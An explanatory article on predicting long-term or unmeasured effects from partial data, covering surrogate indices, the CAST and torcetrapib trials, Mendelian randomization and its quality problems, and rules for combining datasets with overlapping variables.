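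Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices that have correctly predicted long-term effects, so that future studies would know which early outcomes to record. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method more broadly in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine randomized trials in poorer countries. The trials included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, perhaps because the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Its standard errors were about half as large as those of estimates from the actual long-term outcomes.

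Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the long-term effect. This is risky for any single programme, because confounding between early and late outcomes often makes the index overestimate the effect.

### Two weeks of data at Netflix

Online companies can run far more back-tests than economists. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 past experiments on Netflix's personalization algorithms, in which 1,098 groups of users each received a changed version. They used only the first 14 days of data to predict each change's effect on average daily behaviour over 63 days. The surrogates were the daily values of the same measure, and they fitted the prediction model to data from the same users before the test or from a similar experiment.

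The researchers assumed that Netflix would launch a change if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Decisions based on the index agreed with decisions based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% also qualified at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. Netflix would have launched 65% of the changes that qualified at 63 days if it had used the index.

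The 95% agreement is only about five percentage points better than never launching anything, which would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. Together, the three percentages imply that only about 95 in every 1,000 changes qualified at 63 days. Using the index would have meant launching about 62 of these, missing 33 and launching 16 that did not qualify.

As in the GAIN test, the outcome includes the early period, here 14 of the 63 days, so any chance difference between the groups in those days affects both results. The 63-day result is also only an estimate, and errors in it may explain some of the disagreements.

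For Netflix, the time saved may still outweigh the missed launches. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 53% more experiments to make up for them (1/0.65 ≈ 1.53), while shortening tests from two months to two weeks could make room for up to 300% more. This argument holds only if extra experiments cost little and there are enough good ideas to test. It would not apply to a government choosing a single training programme.

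The Netflix tests also provide little evidence about effects that take longer than two months to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for a short-term effect to have the opposite sign from the long-term one, but the paper lists several cases. Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4% more posts after one month but were less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's after three months.

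Reversals may be more common than the known cases suggest, because companies usually stop experiments when the early results look bad and never learn whether the effect would have changed.

### When the forecast has the wrong sign

Suppose a treatment raises a short-term outcome S by 10, and each unit of S adds 0.5 to a long-term outcome Y. The forecast effect on Y is 10 × 0.5 = +5. If the treatment also lowers Y by 8 through a path that does not involve S, the true effect is 5 − 8 = −3. The experiment ended before the harm appeared, and the second dataset does not record who received the treatment, so neither reveals the error.

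Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that it can also happen without a second path. Keen users of a website click more and stay longer, so retention could rise by 0.5 per click in the second dataset even if each extra click actually reduces retention by 0.3. A change that adds 10 clicks would again have a forecast effect of +5 and a true effect of −3.

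The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a real and deadly example. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. CAST began in 1987 to test whether suppressing them would save lives. It randomized only patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs, so the effect on the surrogate was in little doubt.

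After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. At the placebo rate, about 37 fewer of the treated patients would have died.

The drugs can cause fatal heart rhythms, which is a second path like the −8 in the example. Confounding may also have contributed. If a badly damaged heart causes both irregular beats and death, suppressing the beats may bring no benefit, because it does not repair the heart. CAST measured the total effect, so we cannot tell from it whether the drugs had no benefit or had one that a larger harm outweighed.

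Recording more early outcomes might not have helped. The review *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about equally common in both groups but killed more of the patients on the drugs. An index based on counts of these events would have missed the harm. HDL cholesterol also later failed as a surrogate.

An analyst who cannot rule out a second path can report a range instead of a single forecast. If the path could add or subtract at most 2 in the example, the effect lies between 3 and 7. The effect would be negative only if the path subtracted more than 5. With no limit on the path, the range is usually too wide to be useful. In Riverside, Athey and colleagues found that without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data were consistent with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points. *A Sensitivity Analysis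 of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the effect if the analyst specifies how closely treatment and late outcome remain related among people with the same early outcomes. If the analyst cannot specify this, the method gives a range.

### Methods that need weaker conditions

Some confounders, such as motivation or education, affect who gets treatment and both the early and late outcomes. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (Imbens, Kallus and colleagues, 2022) uses the early outcomes to correct for these persistent confounders. Unlike the surrogate index, this method requires the second dataset to record the treatment.

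They divide the early outcomes into three successive periods, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The first period may affect S₃ and Y only through the second, apart from the influence of the confounder, U. The method looks for a bridge function h, a formula whose average depends on U in exactly the same way as the average of Y does:

E[Y | S₂, T, U, X] = E[h(S₃, S₂, T, X) | S₂, T, U, X].

Nobody has measured U, but S₁ can take its place in this equation if it carries enough information about U. As a simplified example, suppose each point of motivation adds one point to a score S₃ and $100 to later earnings, but half the variation in S₃ is luck. A regression of earnings on S₃ gives only $50 per point, because many high scores are partly due to luck. An earlier score S₁ also includes luck, but it is unrelated to the luck in S₃. People who differ by 10 points on S₁ differ by an average of 5 points on S₃ and $500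 in earnings, and dividing $500 by 5 gives the correct $100 per point.

The analyst then averages h over the treated and untreated groups in the experiment. Randomization gives both groups the same distribution of motivation, so the difference between the averages is the long-term effect. The method allows the treatment to affect Y directly, since the second dataset records treated people's later outcomes. In CAST, this would have required long-term records of patients who already took the drugs. Such records don't exist for a treatment that nobody has used before.

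Imbens and colleagues tested the method on GAIN data, using San Diego as the experiment. They created confounding in the Riverside data by sampling people so that education was linked to treatment, then deleting the education records. They used the first six quarters as surrogates to predict employment in the 20th. Their doubly robust estimator, stabilized by a penalty on large coefficients, had an average error 68% to 95% lower than that of a simple comparison of treated and untreated people in Riverside. An earlier method, which assumes there is no persistent confounding, reduced the error by at most 40%.

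The new method was also far more accurate when the researchers had added no confounding, so correcting for confounding cannot explain all of its advantage. In one setting, without the penalty, a few extreme estimates raised the method's average error to more than four times that of the simple comparison.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, address hidden confounding when the second dataset does not record the treatment. They use two kinds of measurement that reflect the confounder, such as test scores from before a training programme and a survey of job-search confidence after it. In an application to Job Corps, an American training programme, their estimates closely matched the experimental results where the ordinary index was biased. They still have to assume that the treatment affects Y only through S, because a direct effect cannot be identified when no dataset contains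 both the treatment and Y.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) develops another option for companies with many past experiments. If a past experiment raised weekly viewing by 2 hours and later retention by 1 percentage point, each extra hour raised retention by 0.5 points, assuming the tested change affected retention only through viewing. Viewers' free time or enthusiasm cannot explain the difference between the groups because they were randomized.

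When the effects are small, chance can bring the confounding back. If one group happens to contain keener users, both its viewing and its retention will look better. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to reveal this by randomly reshuffling the treatment labels, which removes any real effect but leaves a strong relation between the early and late results. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. The analyst also needs at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates in the index, and those experiments must test similar kinds of change. For example, an index learned from experiments on notifications could be badly wrong about a change to the ranking of posts.

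## HDL cholesterol and heart disease

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including high-density lipoprotein (HDL) and low-density lipoprotein (LDL). Heart attacks are less common in people with high HDL and more common in people with high LDL. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) pooled cohort studies of more than 25,000 people and found that the odds of a heart attack were 38% lower for each extra standard deviation of HDL.

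The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that exchanges cholesterol between HDL and other particles. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes an early study of healthy volunteers in which the drug raised HDL by up to 90%. People with high HDL have less heart disease, so combining the two findings suggests that the drug should prevent heart disease. This forecast uses HDL as a surrogate, so it depends on the conditions described in the previous section.

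### The torcetrapib trial

The ILLUMINATE trial tested the forecast on 15,067 patients with cardiovascular disease or diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, which lowers LDL, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the patients taking torcetrapib. The review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL rose from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

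In the pooled cohorts, the odds ratio for a heart attack was 0.70 for every 15 mg/dL of extra HDL. A rise of 34 mg/dL should therefore have cut the odds by about 55% (0.70^(34/15) ≈ 0.45). The fall in LDL should have lowered them slightly further.

Instead, people on torcetrapib had a hazard ratio of 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death from any cause (1.14 to 2.19). The organizers stopped the trial in December 2006, after patients had been in it for a median of 18 months. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths. Among the roughly 7,500 people on torcetrapib, that is about 90 more people with a cardiovascular event and 30 more deaths.

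### Two explanations

One explanation is that the second link was confounded. Exercise, for example, raises HDL and may protect the heart in other ways. If such common causes produce the whole correlation, raising HDL with a drug does not protect the heart. The other explanation is that HDL does protect the heart, but torcetrapib did more harm in some other way.

There is good evidence of another route. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg, and it also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that the drug also raises blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP, so this effect cannot come from blocking CETP.

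It is less clear that blood pressure caused the deaths. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. But nobody randomized patients to a large or small rise, and those with a large rise may have been healthier to begin with. A later analysis of the trial found that deaths were more common among treated patients with a large fall in potassium, another effect of aldosterone, but that comparison was not randomized either.

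*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that a harmful side effect is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to cancel an enormous expected benefit. The review adds percentages, but risks multiply. If HDL had cut the risk to 0.45 of its former level, the side effect would have had to multiply it by 1.25/0.45, or about 2.8. A 5.4-point rise in blood pressure would not normally increase risk nearly that much. However, the argument doesn't account for the possibility that differences in HDL between people in cohorts had lasted for decades, while 18 months on a drug might deliver only part of the benefit.

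Later drugs of the same class separated the two explanations better. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that dalcetrapib raised HDL by 40% in a large trial. The drug did not have torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, but it still did not reduce cardiovascular events. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and had no benefit either.

In REVEAL, a trial of about 30,000 people published in 2017, anacetrapib reduced major coronary events by 9%. It also raised HDL by 43 mg/dL, which, based on the cohorts, should have reduced events by about 64%. But the drug lowered non-HDL cholesterol too, by 17 mg/dL. The trial's design paper, *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, notes that lowering LDL by 40 mg/dL reduces coronary events by about a fifth. On that basis, a fall of 17 mg/dL should multiply the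 risk by 0.80^(17/40) = 0.91, which accounts for the whole 9% reduction without any effect from HDL.

Each explanation therefore probably accounts for a different part of the result. Several drugs with different side effects lacked the expected benefit, including niacin, which raises HDL without blocking CETP. Confounding of the second link is the simplest explanation for this. The extra deaths occurred only with torcetrapib, so they were probably caused by a separate effect that the other drugs lack.

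### Dividing one study's result by another's

Nobody has to give people a drug to find out whether HDL protects them, because some people inherit higher HDL. Parents pass on their gene variants at random, so carriers of a variant should differ from non-carriers only in what the variant does. Mendelian randomization uses this as a natural experiment. The two-sample version takes the variant's effect on HDL from one study and its effect on disease from another, then divides:

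effect of HDL on disease = (variant's effect on disease) / (variant's effect on HDL).

The two studies share the variant but not HDL or disease, so combining them is another way of joining datasets with overlapping variable sets. For example, Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the gene LIPG, carried by about 2.6% of people, that weakens an enzyme affecting HDL. In four cohorts, carriers had HDL about 0.29 standard deviations higher than other people. In 20 studies (including those four) with 20,913 heart-attack patients and 95,407 other people, carriers had an odds ratio for heart attack of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

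The division uses logarithms. Since ln(0.99) = −0.010, the ratio is −0.010/0.29 = −0.035, which converts back to an odds ratio of 0.97 per standard deviation of HDL. The same calculation for the ends of the interval gives 0.64 to 1.43. The cohorts' figure of 0.62 is just outside this range.

### What the ratio assumes

Burgess, Woolf and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization*, list three requirements for the variant:

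- It is associated with the exposure, here HDL.
- It is not associated with the disease through a confounder.
- It affects the disease only through the exposure.

Data can verify only the first assumption. The third often fails because many genes affect several traits. The table shows the results of the division for five variants from Voight and colleagues, with one standard deviation of HDL taken as 0.48 mmol/L.

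| Gene | Effect on HDL (mmol/L) | Effect on other blood fats (mmol/L) | Change in heart-attack risk | Implied odds ratio per SD of HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APOA cluster | +0.05 | Triglycerides −0.27, LDL −0.09 | −10% | 0.36 |
| LPL | +0.08 | Triglycerides −0.24 | −12% | 0.46 |
| CETP | +0.10 | LDL −0.03 | −4% | 0.82 |
| LIPG | +0.14 | None detected | −1% | 0.97 |
| LIPC | +0.05 | Triglycerides +0.07 | +4% | 1.46 |

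The first two variants also lower triglycerides considerably, and this may be what protects the carriers. An analyst who used only those two variants would instead conclude that HDL protects even more than the cohorts suggest. The LIPG variant is more informative because Voight and colleagues looked for effects on other risk factors, including blood pressure and body weight, and detected none, though they could not rule out effects that nobody had measured.

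The two-sample version also assumes that both samples represent the same population. This assumption can be relaxed, as long as the variant's effect on HDL and HDL's effect on disease are the same in both populations. The variant may be more common in one population than the other, because the ratio uses effects per copy of the variant.

Even the first part of this assumption can fail, because genetic studies often record a marker that is usually inherited with the variant that affects HDL, rather than the variant itself. Suppose carriers of a marker have HDL 0.30 standard deviations higher in the first study but only 0.15 higher in the second population, where the marker and variant are inherited together less often. If each standard deviation of HDL lowers the log odds of disease by 0.4, carriers in the second study will have log odds 0.06 lower. Dividing 0.06 by the first study's 0.30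 gives an estimated reduction of 0.2 per standard deviation, half the true effect.

*Two-Sample Instrumental Variable Analyses using Heterogeneous Samples* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives a pair of markers whose squared correlation is 0.99 in Europeans and 0.38 in Africans. A selection diagram would show such a difference as an arrow from S into HDL. An analyst can't test for it with the two studies alone, because the second does not record HDL.

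A further assumption is that, within each population, the variant's effect on the exposure is uncorrelated across people with the exposure's effect on the outcome. Suppose that in half of the people a variant raises the exposure by 3 units and each unit lowers the outcome by 2 points, while in the other half it raises the exposure by 1 unit and the exposure has no effect. On average, the variant then lowers the outcome by 3 points and raises the exposure by 2 units. Dividing the change in outcome by the change in exposure gives −1.5, but the true average effect of a unit of exposure is −1.

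*Towards more plausible point-identifying assumptions in two-sample Mendelian randomization* (Hartwig, Davies and Davey Smith, 2026) proves that the ratio gives the average effect if these two kinds of variation are uncorrelated and the effect of the exposure is linear within each group of people. Earlier work usually assumed that both effects were the same for everyone. Hartwig and colleagues consider their condition less plausible for yes-or-no outcomes, such as heart attacks.

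Finally, predicting a drug's effect from the variant requires assuming that the two change HDL in relevantly similar ways. The LIPG variant acts from birth and through one enzyme, so Voight and colleagues conclude only that some genetic mechanisms that raise HDL do not seem to prevent heart attacks.

### Predicting the risk of carriers

Voight and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, which makes it a back-test. They predicted the carriers' risk by combining the variant's effect on HDL with the cohorts' relation between HDL and heart attacks. The predicted odds ratio was roughly 0.62^0.29 = 0.87, or 13% lower odds. The odds ratio in data on the carriers' actual heart attacks, which had not been used in the prediction, was 0.99.

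The variant serves as the randomized intervention that Janzing suggested including in held-out data, so this back-test could distinguish a protective effect of HDL from a correlation due entirely to common causes.

The study was also large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a 13% reduction, but the LIPG result alone is not overwhelming evidence. The prediction is itself uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 0.91. The gap between the prediction and the result is about two standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

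A second test used a score built from 14 common variants that affect HDL but showed no clear effect on LDL or triglycerides. The score's weights came from a study of about 100,000 people, and the data on heart attacks came from another collection of studies. As a positive control, the researchers built a similar score for LDL, which drug trials had already shown to cause heart disease.

| Odds ratio for a heart attack per standard deviation | Cohorts | Genetic score |
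|---|---|---|
| HDL | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| LDL | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

The LDL result makes it harder to blame the HDL result on the method or on poor data about heart attacks. The two LDL estimates, which Voight and colleagues call concordant, agree only in direction. The genetic estimate is larger than the cohort estimate by more than chance would easily explain, perhaps because variants act over a whole lifetime. If so, cohorts may poorly predict the size of a genetic effect even when the relation is causal.

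*Biomedical consequences of elevated cholesterol-containing lipoproteins and apolipoproteins* challenges the usual interpretation of the HDL score result because its interval is wide. The paper's Mendelian randomization gives an odds ratio of 0.75 per standard deviation of HDL (0.70 to 0.80), well inside the earlier interval. But a narrow interval does not rule out that the genetic variants affect heart disease through routes other than HDL. If the same odds ratio applied to drugs, the rise in HDL on anacetrapib, about 2.3 standard deviations, should have roughly halved coronary events. Although the trial lasted four years rather than a lifetime, an HDL benefit of that size should have been visible on top of the effect of lowering LDL.

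Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024), in *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings*, credit the method with correctly predicting that raising HDL would not help. This was a prediction for evacetrapib, but hindsight for torcetrapib and niacin, whose trials had ended before 2012.

### Mass production

Voight and colleagues needed a large collaboration to assemble their data. Today, public databases list the effects of millions of variants on thousands of traits. Free software downloads the numbers and does the division, so an analyst only has to choose an exposure and an outcome.

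A decade before Stender and colleagues wrote, about 100 Mendelian randomization papers appeared each year. More than 3,000 appeared in 2023. Using a different database, Pruller, Mockridge and Vousden count just over 6,500 for 2024 in *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One* (2025). PLOS One alone received nearly 1,800 Mendelian randomization submissions that year. Hemani, Stender and colleagues looked through about a hundred of the most recent papers for *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* (2025) and judged that the large majority showed signs of low quality.

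Some of the faults concern the question itself. Burgess and colleagues give the example of chopstick use. In a Western population, variants that predict it would mostly be markers of ancestry and culture, so they would also predict everything else that differs between ancestral and cultural groups. Researchers have made similar mistakes with air pollution, where variants that "predict" exposure probably reflect social status, which affects where people live. Gut bacteria are another popular exposure, but the genes linked to them tend to have many other effects.

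Other faults come from using data without knowing their origin. Yang, Sun and Lawlor (2024), in *Inaccurate measures of outcomes in the two-sample Mendelian randomization*, criticize a paper on vitamin D and miscarriage that took its number of miscarriages from a public file, probably produced in a batch run over all the available variables.

Even a flawless analysis can mislead if nobody knows how many others the researcher tried. If a researcher tests 1,000 pairs of unrelated exposures and outcomes, about 50 will show a significant effect by chance at the usual 5% level, and the researcher could publish only those. OpenGWAS, the main public database, grew from about 20,000 annual users in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025. Hemani and colleagues report that searches per user have also risen massively, and they suspect that some users are hunting for positive results.

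Part of the output comes from paper mills, companies that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. AI's contribution is less clear. Hemani and colleagues say that people with little expertise can produce entire papers using language models linked to the analysis tools, and AI research agents can automate still more.

*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined papers based on 36 health datasets. For nine of the datasets, the number of papers had grown far faster than its earlier trend, with 11,577 more papers in 2025 than expected. Not all of these papers used Mendelian randomization, but one of the nine datasets was FinnGen, a Finnish genetic study whose public results are often used for it. Papers mentioning FinnGen increased 5.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, and the share with "causal" in the title rose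 from 17% to 31%.

The counts show that production accelerated as AI writing tools spread after late 2022, but they don't establish that AI caused the increase. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell paper mills from individuals using language models, and some datasets grew in popularity because they released new data.

### How journals responded

Stender and colleagues advise editors to reject any paper whose only evidence is a two-sample analysis. They point out that a public website already lists the results for every combination of exposure and outcome in OpenGWAS, so such a paper adds nothing a reader couldn't look up in minutes. They also offer reviewers a ready-made rejection letter.

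*PLOS One* introduced a special screen in April 2024. Authors must complete a standard reporting checklist, explain what their paper adds to earlier ones and confirm the finding in a second dataset. Staff now issue almost all the rejections, which academic editors used to handle. The *European Journal of Epidemiology* also refuses to review papers without the checklist. The method's share of submissions there rose from 3% in 2020 to 13% in 2024.

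These rules save reviewers' time, but they test the assumptions only weakly. Burgess and colleagues warn that a paper can follow every guideline and still be useless. Replication in a second dataset catches chance findings, but a variant that correlates with social status in one dataset will probably do so in the next.

A better test is to use controls with known answers, as Voight and colleagues did with the LDL score. A newer, non-linear form of Mendelian randomization estimates separate effects for people with low and high levels of an exposure. It had suggested that vitamin D greatly reduces deaths among people who have little of it. Other researchers then applied the method to age and chromosomal sex, which vitamin D cannot affect, and found apparent effects on both. One of the main vitamin D papers has since been retracted and replaced with a version that reports no effect. Stender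 and colleagues note that another paper has used the non-linear method to claim that raising HDL would reduce heart disease risk in 70% of the participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

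## Predicting correlations between variables never measured together

Two-sample Mendelian randomization combines two studies using a genetic variant that is inherited at random. Most datasets with overlapping variables don't share a randomized variable, but the pattern of independences within each is sometimes enough to predict the correlation between two variables that were never measured together.

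Suppose a town has recorded daily rainfall (X) and the number of flooded cellars (W) for many years. At first it also measured the river level at an upstream gauge (Y), and later it replaced that gauge with one at the town bridge (Z). Nobody read both gauges on the same day, so one dataset contains X, Y and W and the other contains X, Z and W. The town wants to know how closely the two river levels are correlated.

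### The four-variable rule

Tsamardinos, Triantafillou and Lagani (2012), in *Towards Integrative Causal Analysis of Heterogeneous Data Sets and Studies*, give a rule for inferring that two variables are dependent when no dataset contains both. Suppose one dataset records rainfall, cellar flooding and the water level upstream, and another records rainfall, cellar flooding and the water level at the bridge. In each dataset, rainfall helps predict flooding, but not once the water level is known. If there are no other independences in either dataset, faithfulness implies that the upstream level and the level at the bridge are dependent.

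Any dependence between X and W has to run along some route in the causal graph. Knowing Y removes the dependence, so every such route passes through Y. Knowing Z also removes it, so every route passes through Z too. There can't be one route through Y and a separate one through Z, because X would then still help predict W when only Y is known. The four variables therefore form a chain in which Y and Z are neighbours, in the order X–Y–Z–W or X–Z–Y–W.

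The argument fails if effects happen to cancel, which violates faithfulness. Suppose Y and Z are independent and each affects both X and W. The correlations are 0.6 for X–Y and Z–W, and 0.3 for X–Z and Y–W, so Y and Z each contribute 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the correlation between X and W. If a hidden common cause of X and W contributes exactly −0.18, it cancels Z's contribution when Y is held fixed, and Y's contribution when Z is held fixed. Both datasets would then show the required pattern, and the rule would wrongly predict that Y and Z are dependent.

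### Fourteen graphs with one link in common

A partial ancestral graph shows what the independences in a dataset reveal about causes when some common causes may be unmeasured. Each end of a link carries one of three marks. A plain end means the variable there affects the variable at the other end, an arrowhead means it does not, and a circle means the data don't determine whether it does. In the smoke alarm example, the graph would be smoke ∘→ alarm ←∘ weak battery. The data show that the alarm causes neither smoke nor weak batteries, but not whether smoke sets off the alarm or some hidden factor causes both.

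The town's datasets contain even less information about direction. The first gives X ∘–∘ Y ∘–∘ W and the second gives X ∘–∘ Z ∘–∘ W, with a circle at every end. The table lists the graphs that fit both datasets if the order is X–Y–Z–W. A double-headed arrow (↔) means that two variables share a hidden cause and neither affects the other.

| Link between Y and Z | Graphs that fit both datasets |
|---|---|
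| Y affects Z | X → Y → Z → W, X ← Y → Z → W, X ↔ Y → Z → W |
| Z affects Y | X ← Y ← Z → W, X ← Y ← Z ← W, X ← Y ← Z ↔ W |
| Hidden common cause | X ← Y ↔ Z → W |

In the other combinations of arrows, two arrowheads meet at Y or at Z. A common effect doesn't transmit dependence between its causes, so X and W would be independent, but they are dependent. Swapping Y and Z gives seven more graphs, for a total of 14.

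No single partial ancestral graph can represent all 14 graphs, because they don't all have the same links. For example, X and Y are linked in the first dataset, which lacks Z, but in the order X–Z–Y–W they are connected only through Z. The only link that all 14 share is between Y and Z, the two variables never measured together. Under faithfulness, directly linked variables stay dependent given any other variables, so the rule also predicts that Y and Z are dependent given X, given W and given both. Later algorithms merge graphs with many more variables.

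### Computing the strength

If all effects are linear and the variables are normally distributed, the correlation between two variables in a chain is the product of the correlations along the way. Suppose the first dataset gives 0.8 for X–Y and 0.42 for Y–W, and the second gives 0.56 for X–Z and 0.6 for Z–W. In the order X–Y–Z–W, the town can calculate the missing correlation in two ways:

- X–Z is the product of X–Y and Y–Z, so Y–Z = 0.56/0.8 = 0.7.
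- Y–W is the product of Y–Z and Z–W, so Y–Z = 0.42/0.6 = 0.7.

The order X–Z–Y–W inverts both fractions and gives 1.43, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The upstream gauge must therefore be next to rainfall in the chain, and only the seven graphs in the table remain.

The two estimates must agree if the independences hold, so their agreement provides no confirmation beyond the independences themselves. Independence given Y makes the X–W correlation 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.336, and independence given Z makes it 0.56 × 0.6, which must be the same number. Dividing both products by 0.8 × 0.6 shows that the two fractions, 0.42/0.6 and 0.56/0.8, are equal. In real samples they differ slightly, and Tsamardinos and colleagues average them. They make no prediction if one fraction is below 1 and the other is above it.

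The estimates are also too large on average, because the rule uses only correlations that are statistically significant. In a simulation with 70 observations and a true correlation of 0.2, the significant results averaged 0.32. Selecting significant results inflates small correlations more than large ones, and the smaller correlation is always in the numerator of the rule's fraction. The researchers corrected for this with a linear adjustment fitted to their other datasets.

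### A test on twenty datasets

The researchers tested the rule on 20 datasets from fields such as forestry, insurance, crime and gene expression. They randomly split the rows of each dataset into three equal parts. For each set of four variables, they ignored Z in the first part and Y in the second, and checked any prediction about Y and Z in the third. They counted a prediction as accurate if Y and Z were significantly dependent in the third part at the 5% level.

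They compared four ways of making predictions:

- The full rule requires 12 test results, six in each of the first two parts. X and W must be independent given Y (or Z), and every other pair of variables tested must be dependent, both alone and given the third variable where the chain implies it.
- A version with fewer tests checks only three of the six results in each part, because the other three follow from them under faithfulness.
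- Transitivity predicts that Y and Z are dependent whenever both are correlated with X.
- Guessing picks pairs at random.

| Dataset | Predictions by the full rule | Full rule | Fewer tests | Transitivity | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer proteins | 539,165 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Breast cancer gene expression | 1,833 | 84% | 49% | 34% | 20% |
| Digit recognition | 423 | 95% | 71% | 59% | 14% |
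| Infant mortality | 22 | 95% | 64% | 36% | 11% |
| Ohsumed text collection | 0 | – | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Average of all datasets with predictions | | 96% | 69% | 55% | 39% |

The averages exaggerate the full rule's advantage, because it made no predictions in five datasets, and the other methods did badly in four of them. On the 15 datasets where the full rule made predictions, the version with fewer tests averaged 79%, transitivity 65% and guessing 45%. Each dataset also has equal weight in the average, so one correct prediction in a bibliographic dataset counts as much as the half a million predictions about ovarian cancer proteins, where almost any guess would have been right. The results for digits and infant mortality are more impressive, since few pairs of variables in those datasets are dependent.

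The full rule often makes no prediction because it requires all 12 test results to be clear. A result counts as dependence if its p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme) is at most 0.05, as independence if it is at least 0.3, and as unclear if it falls in between. Chains of weak correlations rarely pass because the correlation between their ends is hard to detect. If the X–Y and Y–W correlations are both 0.2, the X–W correlation is only 0.04, which a test on 1,000 rows would detect about a quarter of the time. In the breast cancer data, the version with fewer tests made 141,643 predictions, 77 times as many as the full rule.

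If faithfulness held and every test result were correct, the extra tests would not affect accuracy. In data simulated from three known causal graphs, the two versions usually differed by less than 5 percentage points, but in the breast cancer data they differed by 35. Tsamardinos and colleagues think violations of faithfulness are the most likely explanation, since the extra tests can detect some of them. Making the other methods' significance thresholds up to 100 times stricter improved their accuracy but did not eliminate the difference.

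Violations can be near-violations, in which a dependence exists but is too weak to detect, as well as exact cancellations like the −0.18 in the earlier example. In the breast cancer data, the extra tests could only have caught near-violations, because the researchers tested for linear correlations, and with those the extra dependences follow from the basic ones by arithmetic. Suppose X and W are independent causes of Y, each with a correlation of 0.3 with Y. Given Y, the correlation between X and W is about −0.1. Each third of the breast cancer data has only about 95 rows, so roughly half the time the version with fewer tests would find X and W independent given Y and wrongly treat Y as the middle of a chain. The full rule would usually avoid this mistake, because it also requires X and W to be correlated when Y is ignored.

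Statistical significance in the third part is an imperfect measure of accuracy. With 95 rows, a true correlation of 0.2 is significant only about half the time, so some correct predictions counted as errors. The forestry data had almost 194,000 rows in the third part, so even a negligible correlation of 0.005 would usually count as a success. About 5% of independent pairs also pass the test by chance. The researchers scored the simulated predictions against the known graph, which avoids these problems but makes the simulations harder to compare with the real data. The random split also guaranteed that all three parts came from the same population. Datasets from different hospitals or countries would be a harder test.

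### Statistical matching and maximum entropy

Statistical matching usually assumes that Y and Z are independent given the shared variables. In the river example, this assumption gives a correlation of 0.52 instead of 0.7. It also contradicts faithfulness, because Y and Z are linked in all 14 graphs and should therefore stay dependent given X and W.

An analyst can also drop both assumptions and calculate the range of values compatible with the known correlations. For Y–Z, that range is 0.11 to 0.93. It excludes zero, which shows without the rule that the two levels are correlated, but this is unusual. In the eight datasets where Tsamardinos and colleagues compared the two approaches, the range excluded zero in at most a quarter of the cases where the full rule made a prediction, and in some datasets in only about 1%.

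They also compared predicted correlations with those measured in the third part. In these eight datasets, the correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.76 for the four-variable rule and 0.47 for statistical matching with the same two shared variables. When matching could use all the other variables in a group, usually 48, the average rose to 0.79. The comparison is rough because the methods made predictions about different pairs. Even with two shared variables, matching had a slightly smaller average error than the rule (0.14 against 0.16). Matching tends to predict values near zero, which keeps errors small when most correlations are small.

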